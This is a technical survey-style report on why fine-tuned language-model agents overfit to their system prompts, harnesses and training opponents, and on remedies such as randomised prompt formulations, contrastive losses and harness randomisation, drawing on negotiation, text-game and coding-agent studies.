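# Randomised system prompts and mixed opponent pools in the fine-tuning of language-model agents

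## How an agent is fine-tuned, and what it can overfit to

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step it reads what has happened so far, chooses an action, usually a call to a software tool, and reads the result. Developers improve an agent at a particular job by fine-tuning, which is further training on that job after the model has already learned from a very large body of text. A fine-tuned agent often does well in the setting where it practised and clearly worse when that setting changes. Randomised system prompts and mixed opponent pools are two remedies for this form of overfitting. Developers vary the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, and often the software around the agent, from one practice attempt to the next. Where the job involves another party, as a negotiation or a game does, they also draw that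 party from a pool of players that behave differently.

### The prompt, the harness and the opponent

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained agents to haggle over the prices of items from Craigslist and Amazon. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and neither knows the other's. An agent can make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, wait, or walk away. It takes each action through a tool call, a structured command that a program can read and execute. The negotiation ends after ten rounds if the two have not agreed.

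The system prompt is the standing text that comes before all this. For the haggling agents, it contains the role, the price limit, the formula for the value of a deal, the list of tools and the syntax for calling them. It also includes some tactical advice, such as opening aggressively and then making smaller and smaller concessions.

The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, offers it tools, manages its context (the text it can see at a given step) and determines when the model stops. Here the harness is a simulator that reads the tool calls, passes offers between the players and counts the rounds. Coding products such as Claude Code and Codex are much larger harnesses. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into five components: the system prompt, the tool interface, the format of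 results, context management and the workflow. Changing another component can alter what the model reads as much as changing the system prompt does, because, as *OPENFORGE RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model inside a harness no longer sees the raw history of its task.

The opponent is the other party, whose moves help decide the outcome. During training it is normally another language model. Bergemann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 throughout. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers against two buyer models with fixed weights, one of which took part in 80% of the negotiations. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained one side while leaving the other untrained, and separately tried self-play, in which the same trained weights act as both buyer and seller. The choice of opponent matters because the same move can work well against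 one opponent and badly against another. In one car sale that Tabacof and Joglekar reproduce, the buyer objects to $42,500 and offers $40,000, and the trained seller agrees on condition that the deal includes a service plan and accessories. Against a buyer who gave in more easily, holding out for $42,500 might have earned more.

### Learning from recordings and learning from reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce recorded behaviour. Each recording is a rollout, one complete attempt at the task. Bergemann and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, play both buyer and seller, filtered the results, and made one training example from each turn, typically five to ten per negotiation. Each example contains a turn and everything before it, and training raises the probability that the model writes that turn in that context. Yu and colleagues also recorded a stronger model,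 which attempted each task three times, and kept only the successful attempts.

Beyond such filtering, supervised fine-tuning does not distinguish better moves from worse ones. The trainee copies whatever the recordings contain, including the teacher's quirks. Bergemann and colleagues worried about this, so they removed DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning from their trainees' context.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The negotiation reward gives up to half a point each for well-formed tool calls, calls that execute without error, and consistency with the agent's earlier offers and refusals, plus up to one point for the share of the available surplus that the agent captures. If the seller would go down to $300 and the buyer up to $500, a price of $420 gives the seller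 60% of the $200 surplus and the buyer 40%.

A raw score carries little information by itself, since some negotiations are easy and others hopeless. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this by training a second model to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model, typically about as large as the agent, and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem:

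advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then raises the probability of every token (roughly, every word fragment) in an attempt with a positive advantage, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, often the one training started from. Bergemann and colleagues used groups of 8 attempts per negotiation, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 per question, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

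Suppose the agent follows the rules in all eight negotiations of a group, closes four of them at half the surplus and walks away from the other four. Each deal scores 2.0 and each walkaway 1.5. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and the agent shifts towards closing. If all eight had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

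The second case caused trouble because accepting a loss-making price and sensibly walking away both earn zero for surplus, so the reward barely distinguished them. Bergemann and colleagues attribute their mixed results to this. Supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the share of surplus their agents captured, but the agents closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then recovered the deals but lost the gain in surplus.

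*DeepSeekMath* sets out a common scheme in which supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both adjust the probability of each token in a sample of text. Supervised fine-tuning gives every recorded token a weight of one. GRPO takes its samples from the current model and weights tokens by an amount that depends mainly on the advantage. In both methods, the samples come from particular prompts, a particular harness and particular opponents.

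### One training point, many conditions of use

The expected return J(π; p, o) is the average reward that policy π earns over many rollouts with prompt p and opponent o. The policy is the agent's way of choosing actions, in practice the model with its current weights. The prompt p includes both the wording and the harness that delivers it. Items and price limits vary between rollouts, and J averages over them.

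Training with a single prompt template p₀ and a single opponent o₀ searches for the policy that maximises

J(π; p₀, o₀)

which is the value of J at one point. A deployed agent meets many prompts and many counterparts. If D is the distribution they come from, what the developer wants to be high is

the average of J(π; p, o) over pairs (p, o) drawn from D

The training objective does not measure how well an agent performs with prompts or opponents it hasn't trained on. Consider two haggling agents, one that looks up the name of the offer tool in its prompt and one that always writes "make_offer". While the tool has that name, the two agents behave identically and receive the same rewards and advantages, so training does not favour the first. If the tool is renamed, only the first can still trade. Similarly, an agent that has learned at which round GPT-4.1 usually gives way may do worse against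 a different opponent.

Developers have reasons to keep the opponent or the prompt fixed during training. Bergemann and colleagues chose one opponent because it keeps the reward landscape stable and because two agents that learn together can settle into degenerate habits. They say they were not trying to produce a universally robust agent, and they list diverse training opponents among the changes for future work. DeepSeek-AI used one plain template for the first stage of its work to watch reasoning develop without steering its content.

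How wide D is in practice depends on the product. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025), an account by a developer of the company's M2 model, lists what can change within one agent task: the tools, the system prompt, the user's request, the environment of files and services, and the tools' responses. The team had first assumed that training on more tools would be enough. Benchmark scores rose, but performance fell steeply when the team moved the model to a different harness. Open-source developers often cannot avoid such a move because, as Yu and colleagues note, they tend to train in a simplified copy of a harness and deploy in the real one.

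The generalisation gap puts a number on the loss:

gap(π) = J(π; p₀, o₀) − the average of J(π; p, o) over D

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which is mostly about agents other than language models, defines the generalisation gap as expected return in the training contexts minus expected return in the test contexts. A context is anything that stays fixed within an episode but may differ between episodes, so a system prompt and an opponent's identity can both count. Nobody can measure D in full, so researchers estimate the expected test return using prompts, harnesses or opponents held out of training. An agent that Bai and colleagues trained in a single harness scored 59.82 there and averaged 48.12 over 18 held-out harnesses, a gap of 11.70 points.

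A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero but is useless, so the survey recommends judging methods first by test performance and using the gap as a supplement. A large gap may also mean only that the test conditions are harder. Before any fine-tuning, the smaller of the haggling models captured 22.4% of the surplus as a buyer against GPT-4.1 and 11.2% against o3-mini, which took no part in training. After both stages of training, the figures were 20.4% and 11.6%. The untrained model had a slightly larger difference between the two opponents, so the final difference of nearly nine points need not indicate overfitting to GPT-4.1. Bergemann and colleagues attribute it to o3-mini being the stronger bargainer. A fair test therefore needs opponents of similar strength, or at least the untrained model's scores for comparison.

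### Overfitting to tasks, to prompts and to opponents

An agent can also overfit to its tasks. An agent trained to haggle might memorise the usual prices of particular items and then do badly with unfamiliar ones. Researchers check for this by testing agents on new tasks. Bergemann and colleagues set aside 11.5% of their catalogue for testing, and Tabacof and Joglekar kept used-car sales out of training. The usual remedy is to train on more tasks and a wider variety of them. The rest of this report deals with prompts and opponents, where a change can lower the score even if the task stays the same.

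*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) formally defines prompt overfitting. The definition starts with a set of prompt formulations that all preserve information, meaning that the best possible policy could earn as much under any of them. A policy trained on one formulation overfits if its expected reward is significantly lower under some other formulation in the set. Without the condition about information, a rewritten prompt could leave out the price limit, and a worse result would not show that the training was at fault. One bad formulation is enough to meet the definition, whereas the gap above is an average, so an agent can have a small gap and still fail badly under one wording.

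Prompt overfitting in this broad sense includes habits tied to the harness. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, distinguishes format overfitting, where the model depends on one syntax for calling tools, from control-flow overfitting, where it depends on the harness to signal when to reflect and when to stop. The developers wanted the model to become competent at "task solving" rather than "interface adaptation".

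Opponent overfitting means scoring well against the opponents met in training and clearly worse against others of similar strength. It needs a different definition from prompt overfitting because the achievable reward varies between opponents. For example, a stubborn buyer leaves less for any seller. A new opponent can also change which strategy earns most, whereas rewording a prompt does not. Averaging scores across opponents can hide overfitting. One of Tabacof and Joglekar's small sellers improved its pooled score over two unfamiliar buyers, but most of the gain came against the buyer from the same model family as the training buyers.

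### Domain randomisation and nuisance variation

The idea of reducing this overfitting by varying the training data comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot to locate objects on a table after training only on simulated pictures, which differ from real camera images. Instead of trying to make the pictures realistic, they randomised the colours and patterns of every surface, the lights, the camera position and the number of irrelevant objects on the table in each one, hoping that a real image would then appear to the network as "just another variation". The system was an image-recognition network, not a language model, and it did not choose actions. On 480 real webcam images it located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. Including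 irrelevant objects in the training pictures was important, because without them the average error on real images that contained such objects rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Some overfitting remained even with the full method, since the error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm.

Domain randomisation means training under many randomly varied conditions so that the real conditions fall within the range seen in training. This depends on the range being wide enough, or in the right place. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes engineers first building and calibrating a simulator close to the real system, so that random variants of the simulator will cover the real system. The same requirement applies to varying prompts, since a hundred rewordings in one house style may not cover the prompt a customer eventually writes.

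The choice of what to vary also matters. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) treats each observation as the product of a relevant variable, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant one, such as its texture. If the correct answer does not depend on the irrelevant variable, training over many values of it encourages the network to ignore it. Nuisance variation is a change of this kind, one that alters the input but should not alter the right action. For the haggling agent, it includes reordering sections of the system prompt, paraphrasing the rules or renaming the tools. The "right action" here is the offer of $420, not the exact characters that submit it, because the agent must still read a tool's new name to use it. Its bargaining should stay the same.

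Other changes to a prompt change what the agent should do, and the agent must not learn to ignore them. If the seller's minimum rises from $300 to $350, an offer of $320 is no longer acceptable. A training run that randomly changed the price limit but scored every deal against the old $300 would teach the agent to ignore the limit in its prompt. In the system prompt that Bergemann and colleagues use, the price limit, the bargaining tactics and the rules of code syntax are all in one document, so a program that rewrites the whole text at random could easily change an instruction by mistake. For example, a new line telling the agent to make no concession before round eight changes which offers are right, so the reward has to change too, even though the line may look like another paraphrase of the tactics.

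## Overfitting to one prompt

Aissi and colleagues define an agent trained on one formulation of its prompt as overfitted if it earns significantly less under another that carries the same information. A formulation is a rule that turns an observation and a goal into the text of a prompt. The definition covers only the trained policy, so a language model that did badly with the second formulation from the start could count as overfitted even though training did not cause the difference. To attribute the difference to training, one has to know how much the model's performance varied between formulations before training.

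### Sensitivity before fine-tuning

Even without task-specific training, a language model's accuracy can depend heavily on how its prompt is formatted. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the separators, spacing, capital letters and option numbering in prompts. They drew ten formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and compared the best with the worst. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, but on several tasks it was more than 70. In one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning (general training in following instructions) did not remove this sensitivity. Formats that suited one model often did badly with another, so a developer can't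 simply look up a good one.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as right if the model gave it a higher probability than the other valid options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, had a second language model judge what each written answer meant. For Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across 12 prompt templates fell from 0.28 with probability scoring to 0.005 with the judge. But average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers flip in both directions. When human annotators checked a sample of answers from Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates, and only 52% of very hard science questions did. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found the same pattern in four models from two families, where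 the interaction between the phrasing and the example accounted for 54% of the variability per example.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analyses 140,000 outputs from four instruction-tuned models under five formatting styles, and finds that accuracy differed largely because a program could parse some answers and not others. Such parsing failures matter more for agents than for chatbots, because a harness cannot execute a tool call it cannot parse, whereas a human reader may overlook a misplaced bracket.

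The best evidence for agents built on recent models comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task instruction, then divided accuracy with the paraphrases by accuracy with the original. Most frontier models lost very little accuracy on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but several dropped markedly on GAIA, which requires open-ended web research. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded refund request still leads to the same few tool calls, whereas a slight misreading of a research question can start a different search and lead to further errors. This explanation is plausible, though the τ-bench result rests on only 26 tasks. Renaming tool parameters and changing date formats did little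 harm to most models on either benchmark.

The newest models are still somewhat inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups 544 easy questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. With four attempts at each variant, they got all sixteen attempts right in only 85.8% of families on average. Wording explains only part of the drop, because the measure also penalises inconsistent answers to an identical prompt, and some variants change the correct answer.

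### Training on one formulation

In October 2024, Aissi and colleagues made the first clear measurement of what reinforcement learning adds to this sensitivity. They used small models that are now several generations old: Flan-T5 with 78 million and 780 million parameters, and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. The agents played two text games. In BabyAI-Text, an agent moves around a grid using six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and reads sentences like "You see a purple box 2 steps left". In TWC-Medium, the agent reads a description of a room and a list of plausible actions, and has to put misplaced household objects where they belong.

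The same state of a game can appear in four formulations:

- The plain list gives the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory, separated by line breaks.
- The reordered list has the same parts in another order.
- The tagged version encloses each part in markers, like an XML file.
- The prose version runs everything together in ordinary sentences.

In the household game, the prose version also includes an instruction to look for anything out of place and put it away, so it is, if anything, more helpful than the plain list.

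The agents chose from the available actions instead of writing their own. For each action, the software computed the probability that the model would write those words, adjusted it for length, and rescaled the results to add up to one. The agent could therefore never produce a malformed command, and the game recorded whether it had reached the goal. This rules out the scoring problems that Hua and colleagues identified, so if success falls under a new formulation, the agent is choosing worse actions.

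Training used PPO for 500,000 steps, with five random seeds per condition. After training on the plain list alone, both Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of household games with that list, up from at most 45% before training. Success then fell by more than 30% when the prose version replaced the list. In the grid game, success fell by more than 30% with the tagged version. One recorded agent, given the tagged version, looped four times between two actions before it found the right ones.

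Larger models showed the same pattern in the household game. LLaMA 7B succeeded 90% of the time with the training formulation and 72%, 75% and 79% of the time with the others. Flan-T5 with 2.7 billion parameters succeeded 93% of the time with the training formulation and 89%, 84% and 74% of the time with the others.

Training fairly clearly made the 780-million model sensitive to the prompt formulation. Before training, its success rates under the four formulations did not differ detectably in either game (chi-squared test, p = 0.99). After training on the plain list, the differences were significant in the grid game (p = 0.0015) and only just significant in the household game (p = 0.045). The effect of training is less clear for the 78-million model, because its results already varied with the formulation before training.

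In Aissi and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement from fine-tuning carried over to formulations that the agent had never trained on, though a substantial part did not. The smallest model's average success rate over the four formulations of the household game rose from 0.28 to 0.80. Since it scored above 0.90 with the plain list, the other three must have averaged between about 0.73 and 0.77. These results support a milder conclusion than the paper's suggestion that fine-tuning made only superficial updates.

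### States grouped by format

A language model turns its input into vectors of numbers, called hidden representations, and computes its output from them. Aissi and colleagues measured how similar these vectors were by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared different game states in the same prompt formulation, and the same state in different formulations.

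The network grouped its inputs more by formulation than by content. In the smallest model, the vectors for different states in one formulation had an average similarity of 0.992, while those for the same state in two formulations averaged 0.376. Training on the plain list barely changed these figures, which became 0.991 and 0.382. The 780-million-parameter model behaved similarly, with 0.998 and 0.469 before training. GPT-Neo's similarity across formulations was 0.552 before training and 0.539 after.

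This grouping also appears outside game-playing agents. Sclar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a prompt's format from LLaMA-2-7B's hidden representations, and it was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks they analysed.

An agent that wins 90% of its games must be using the content, so the networks represent content as well as format. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.99 are still about eight degrees apart, and differences of that size were evidently enough to select the right action. The distance between formats also does not predict where an agent will fail. In both Flan-T5 models, the prose version of a household state was closer to the plain list than the tagged version was, yet the fall of more than 30% in that game occurred with the prose version.

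A separate analysis estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the chosen action. In the smallest model, training on the plain list shifted influence from the list of possible actions towards the goal when the prompt used that format. With other formulations, different parts had the most influence. This is consistent with the agent's behaviour, which suggested that it had learned to read one layout and did not apply that method consistently to the others.

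### Training on all four formulations

To reduce this overfitting, Aissi and colleagues trained on all four formulations, drawing one at random for each rollout and keeping the total at 500,000 steps. In the household game, the smallest model's average success rose from 0.80 to 0.88, and the differences between formulations were no longer significant (p = 0.99). The 780-million-parameter model gained most in the grid game, where its average rose from 0.63 to 0.85.

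Agents trained on several formulations did not reach the peak performance of those trained on a single one. Aissi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adapting to several formulations is harder. The fixed training budget may also have contributed, since each formulation received only about a quarter of the practice.

Work on supervised fine-tuning suggests that conflict between prompt templates is a further cause. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, computed the weight changes for different templates separately. For 57% to 64% of the weights, at least some templates produced changes in opposite directions, so combining them all in one update partly cancelled the learning. The conflict was strongest in the network's earliest layers. Using a single template per batch worked better, and for the smallest Llama model it raised the score on the worst template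 from 0.210 to 0.363. Prompt-Agnostic Fine-Tuning, which trains on machine-written paraphrases, uses this kind of schedule.

Training on all four formulations barely changed how similar the network's internal representations of the same state were across formulations. The similarity was 0.371 in the smallest model, compared with 0.376 before any training, and 0.47 in the 780-million-parameter model, compared with 0.469. The parts of the prompt that influenced the action also still varied with the formulation.

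### The contrastive loss

Aissi and colleagues then tried to change the representations directly. They added a contrastive loss, a training penalty that pulls some pairs of vectors together relative to others. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays using the plain list only, and PPO computes its usual loss from the rewards.
2. The software takes a game state from these rollouts and writes it out in two formulations, i and j.
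3. It measures the squared distance between the two resulting vectors. Call this d(same state).
4. It takes a different state, writes it in formulation i, and measures its squared distance from the first state in formulation i. Call this d(different state).
5. The penalty is max(d(same state) − d(different state) + 1, 0).

Suppose the distance between two formulations of the same state is 9, and the distance between two different states in the same formulation is 2. The penalty is 9 − 2 + 1 = 8. It reaches zero only when the second distance exceeds the first by at least 1. Training averages the penalty over all pairs of formulations, multiplies it by 0.5 and adds it to the PPO loss.

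The penalty applies to the vector of the prompt's first token. In GPT-Neo the first token cannot normally draw on the text after it, so Aissi and colleagues added an extra token at the start that could. Success rates across the four formulations ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 with the penalty on the first token, compared with 0.66 to 0.85 when it was applied to the average of all the tokens' vectors. The penalty also worked better at early layers than at later ones.

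The agent never earned a reward under three of the four formulations. It met them only through the penalty. Even so, its average success was usually higher than with practice on all four:

| Average success over four formulations | Before training | Plain list only | All four | Plain list plus contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household game, 78M | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Household game, 780M | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
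| Grid game, 78M | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Grid game, 780M | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The method had limits in the grid game. The 780-million-parameter model did slightly worse with it than with training on all four formulations, the smallest model's performance still varied between formulations, and GPT-Neo's performance dropped on the prose one.

A fifth formulation, kept out of training, gave a better test of generalisation. It renamed and reordered the sections and added a context tag. In the household game, the smallest model scored 0.77 after training on all four formulations and 0.92 with the contrastive loss. The 780-million-parameter model scored 0.80 and 0.86, and GPT-Neo scored 0.66 and 0.76. The fifth formulation was not entirely new, though, because its context section repeats the introduction from the prose version almost word for word.

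The contrastive loss improved answers to questions about the household environment as well as play under new layouts. With it, the model chose the right object for a chore 63% of the time, compared with 50% after training on all four formulations, and counted objects correctly 52% of the time, compared with 25%.

### Even behaviour from separate representations

Training on all four formulations made behaviour consistent across them, although their internal representations remained distinct. This can happen if the network learns a separate mapping from each formulation to the right action. Such an agent would do well on all four but might fail on a fifth. The smallest model's results fit this explanation, as it averaged 0.88 on the formulations it was trained on and 0.77 on the new one.

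The mathematics in Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, allows another possibility. Let Δh be the difference between a model's hidden representations of two prompts with the same meaning. To a first approximation,

change in the log probability of the next token ≈ gradient · Δh

where the gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in the representation. The size of this change cannot exceed the length of the gradient times the length of Δh. Liu and Chu found that Δh grows from near zero to about 70 through the layers of Llama 3.2 3B, which leaves room for large differences in output. When they forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity consistently fell.

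But a long Δh doesn't guarantee a large change in the output. If Δh is at right angles to the gradient, the output stays the same to this approximation. Training on four formulations could therefore make the output insensitive to the directions in which those four differ, without bringing their representations any closer. A new format might differ in another direction that training had not addressed. Aissi and colleagues did not test this, so it remains a conjecture.

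On either account, similar scores across the training formulations are weak evidence about performance on a new one. But separate representations do not guarantee failure on a new formulation. After training on all four formulations, GPT-Neo's representations were still separate, yet its success on the fifth did not differ detectably from its success on the others.

Merging the representations may not be necessary for the contrastive loss to work, either. The loss raised the similarity of the same state across formulations to 0.806 in the smallest model, 0.812 in the 780-million model and 0.94 in GPT-Neo. Different states in the same formulation were still more similar, at 0.907, 0.939 and 0.994, so format still outweighed content by this measure, though by much less than before.

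Later work gives some reason to be cautious about the method. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested a related contrastive loss, CoIN, in supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 from unfamiliar tasks. CoIN separated prompts by meaning very well when the network had also read the correct answer, which is where the training penalty applied. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared at the end of the prompt, where the model has to begin its answer. All the methods they tried left a gap of 40% to 57% between the best and worst templates. The results show that a network can satisfy a contrastive penalty without becoming robust, but they don't directly refute the earlier method, because CoIN acts on the answer's tokens and the agents' penalty acted on the start of the prompt.

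It is also unclear how far the agent results extend to current models. The experiments took 10,800 hours on A100 processors and 6,400 on older V100s, and Aissi and colleagues tested the contrastive loss on nothing larger than GPT-Neo. Rabanser and colleagues found that the recent agents they tested still lose accuracy when prompts are paraphrased, but they tested only finished products and had no scores from before fine-tuning. Their results therefore cannot establish whether fine-tuning caused this sensitivity or the models already had it. Finding out would require testing a current model on the same set of prompt formulations before and after reinforcement learning on just one of them.

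## Randomising prompts and harnesses during training

Practice on four prompt formulations made the small game-playing agents in Aissi and colleagues' experiments more consistent. Developers of larger agents use the same remedy with many more prompts, and some of them vary the rest of the harness too. They replace the return under a single prompt, J(π; p₀, o₀), with an average over K variants, and leave the opponent as it was:

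[J(π; p₁, o₀) + J(π; p₂, o₀) + … + J(π; p_K, o₀)] ÷ K

A high average is only useful if it carries over to prompts outside the K. The argument that it will carry over has four premises:

1. The features that vary are nuisance variation, so the right action is the same under every variant.
2. The variants cover what deployment will bring.
3. The model can learn the task under all of them.
4. When the model has to do well under all of them, the cheapest policy to learn is one that ignores the format.

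If a varied feature matters to the task, training teaches the agent to ignore something it needs. If the variants don't cover the deployed prompt, the agent becomes robust to the wrong changes. If the task is too hard under some variants, the agent learns little from them. If a separate habit for each variant is as easy to learn as one general habit, the agent can score well on all K training variants and still fail on a new one.

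The haggling agent's tool for making offers shows why the last premise is plausible. If the tool's name never changes, the agent can just learn to write "make_offer". If the name alternates between three words, the agent has to memorise all three and some cue for which one applies. If the harness generates a new name for every rollout, memorising is useless, and the agent can only trade by reading the name in its prompt. The agent must still read the format, but how it bargains should not depend on it.

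### Prompt-Agnostic Fine-Tuning

Wei, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, apply this argument to the wording of prompts. Their method, Prompt-Agnostic Fine-Tuning, changes the prompt throughout training:

1. Before training, the method generates a diverse set of synthetic prompts for the task.
2. During training, it keeps drawing prompts from this set and builds the training examples around them.
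3. Afterwards, the researchers measure accuracy with prompts that training never used.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example has some content x, such as the state of a negotiation, and a recorded answer y. When a candidate prompt p surrounds the content, the loss is

−log π(y | p(x))

The prompt changes from draw to draw while the target y stays the same. For example, a recorded offer of $420 remains the target whether the rules appear as a numbered list or a paragraph. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answer to p(x), and the reward depends on x and the answer but not on p. Both methods treat the prompt's wording as irrelevant to how good an answer is.

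Wei and colleagues tested the method with supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning on question answering, mathematical reasoning and tool use, and found consistent improvements. Accuracy on unseen prompts was 7% higher than with standard methods, using similar training resources, but this single figure does not show which kind of fine-tuning gained more. They also report inference 3.2 times as fast, which they attribute to the model's lower sensitivity to the prompt. The speedup presumably comes from shorter answers, since varying the training prompts does not make the network smaller.

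A gain on unseen prompts is the right thing to measure, because accuracy on the training prompts could come from memorising them. The gain is stronger evidence about deployment when the unseen prompts differ more from the training prompts. A user with no background in the field may write a prompt unlike any machine-written paraphrase, and testing on held-out prompts from the same generator would not show whether the model can handle it. Question answering and mathematics are also more forgiving than agent work, because they usually need only one reply.

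### Which differences are nuisances

It is fairly safe to assume that paraphrasing a prompt leaves the right answer unchanged, provided the rewording keeps every rule. But the wording can still affect how the model learns to reach that answer. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) call the choice of training prompt a "powerful yet understudied" influence on reinforcement fine-tuning. If they are right, a developer who has found a training prompt that encourages careful work may lose some of the benefit by mixing it with blander ones.

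Varying the harness safely is harder. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes randomly rewriting tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates without changing what the tools do. For example, a tool that takes a file path and a range of lines might have a different name and argument order from one attempt to the next.

This works for coding because a program's correctness doesn't depend on the names of the agent's tools. Each task comes with tests that fail before the bug is fixed and should pass afterwards, and tests that pass beforehand and should keep passing. The same task can therefore appear in many versions of the harness and be scored by the same tests. The negotiation reward that Bergemann and colleagues used would need more care, since it also scores the form of the tool calls. If the harness renamed a tool and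 the scoring program still checked for the old name, the agent would lose points for using the name given in its prompt.

The same team also adds faults: missing or mismatched software packages, commands that fail temporarily, truncated output and noisy logs. Only some of these are nuisance variation. An agent should mostly ignore noise in a log, but it should install a missing package or find another route, and retry a command that fails temporarily. Training with faults that need a response is useful, but it teaches the agent new behaviour for new situations rather than teaching it to ignore variation.

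Real harnesses differ in similar ways. Yu and colleagues used four harnesses to train assistants for everyday office tasks, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. OpenClaw is a much larger harness for personal assistants, ZeroClaw is a lightweight version of it, and Codex is OpenAI's coding harness. Developers can add special tools directly to ReAct and ZeroClaw, but not easily to OpenClaw and Codex, so for those two the researchers described the tools in text files for the model to consult. Before training, the same model solved 32.5% of the tasks in the ClawEval benchmark under ZeroClaw and 12.2% under Codex.

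A habit that is good in one harness may be of little use in another. When Yu and colleagues added reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, the agent's use of the general-purpose command line under ZeroClaw fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of its tool calls, and it used the dedicated tools more. This shift makes sense when the agent can call the dedicated tools directly, but less clearly so in a harness where it must first find and read a description of them.

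Context management raises a further problem because it can remove information. Aissi and colleagues' definition of prompt overfitting covers only formulations that preserve information, so it does not apply to the difference between a harness that keeps the whole history and one that deletes all but the last few steps. A good agent writes notes to a file before the early steps are deleted, but these notes are unnecessary when the harness keeps everything. Varying context management should therefore aim to produce an agent that notices which kind of harness it is in and adjusts its behaviour.

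### Covering what deployment will bring

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* divides overfitting to a harness into three forms and varies the harness along a matching axis for each:

| Form of overfitting | What the agent has come to rely on | What happens in another harness | What the developers vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | One syntax for calling tools | Far more of its calls fail to parse | Structured function calls, code blocks, tagged text |
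| Context structure | The order in which the harness presents earlier steps | Its behaviour gets worse when the layout changes | Full history, a sliding window, summaries, ways of cutting long outputs |
| Control flow | Cues from the harness about when to reflect and when to stop | It fails to plan by itself | Anything from a plain loop to explicit planning and self-reflection |

The developers describe this as domain randomisation at the level of the environment. They argue that the number of harnesses matters less than whether they differ in ways that help the agent generalise. Two harnesses that differ on all three axes might teach an agent more than ten that all use structured function calls and keep the full history, since those ten would teach it one calling syntax and one context layout. The MiniMax team's experience fits this view, since training on more tools had not prepared their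 model for a different harness.

The developers' own selection has two groups of harnesses. The first contains only mini-swe-agent, a small coding harness that never compresses the history, so its records stay close to the raw process of solving the task and give a cleaner training signal. The second contains large products such as Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands, which often compress or rearrange the context. The developers consider these closest to what the model will meet in deployment.

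All this is reasonable, but the developers report no comparison with the same model trained without harness randomisation. They also report no comparison between training on many similar harnesses and training on a few different ones, which their claim about axes would need. They evaluated the model mostly in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, where it scored 65.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, against 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Its best result, 94.9 on PinchBench against 93.5 for Opus 4.8, comes from a benchmark for OpenClaw, another training harness. These scores show that the model performs well in harnesses it trained in, but not that randomisation is the reason or that the model would do as well in a new harness.

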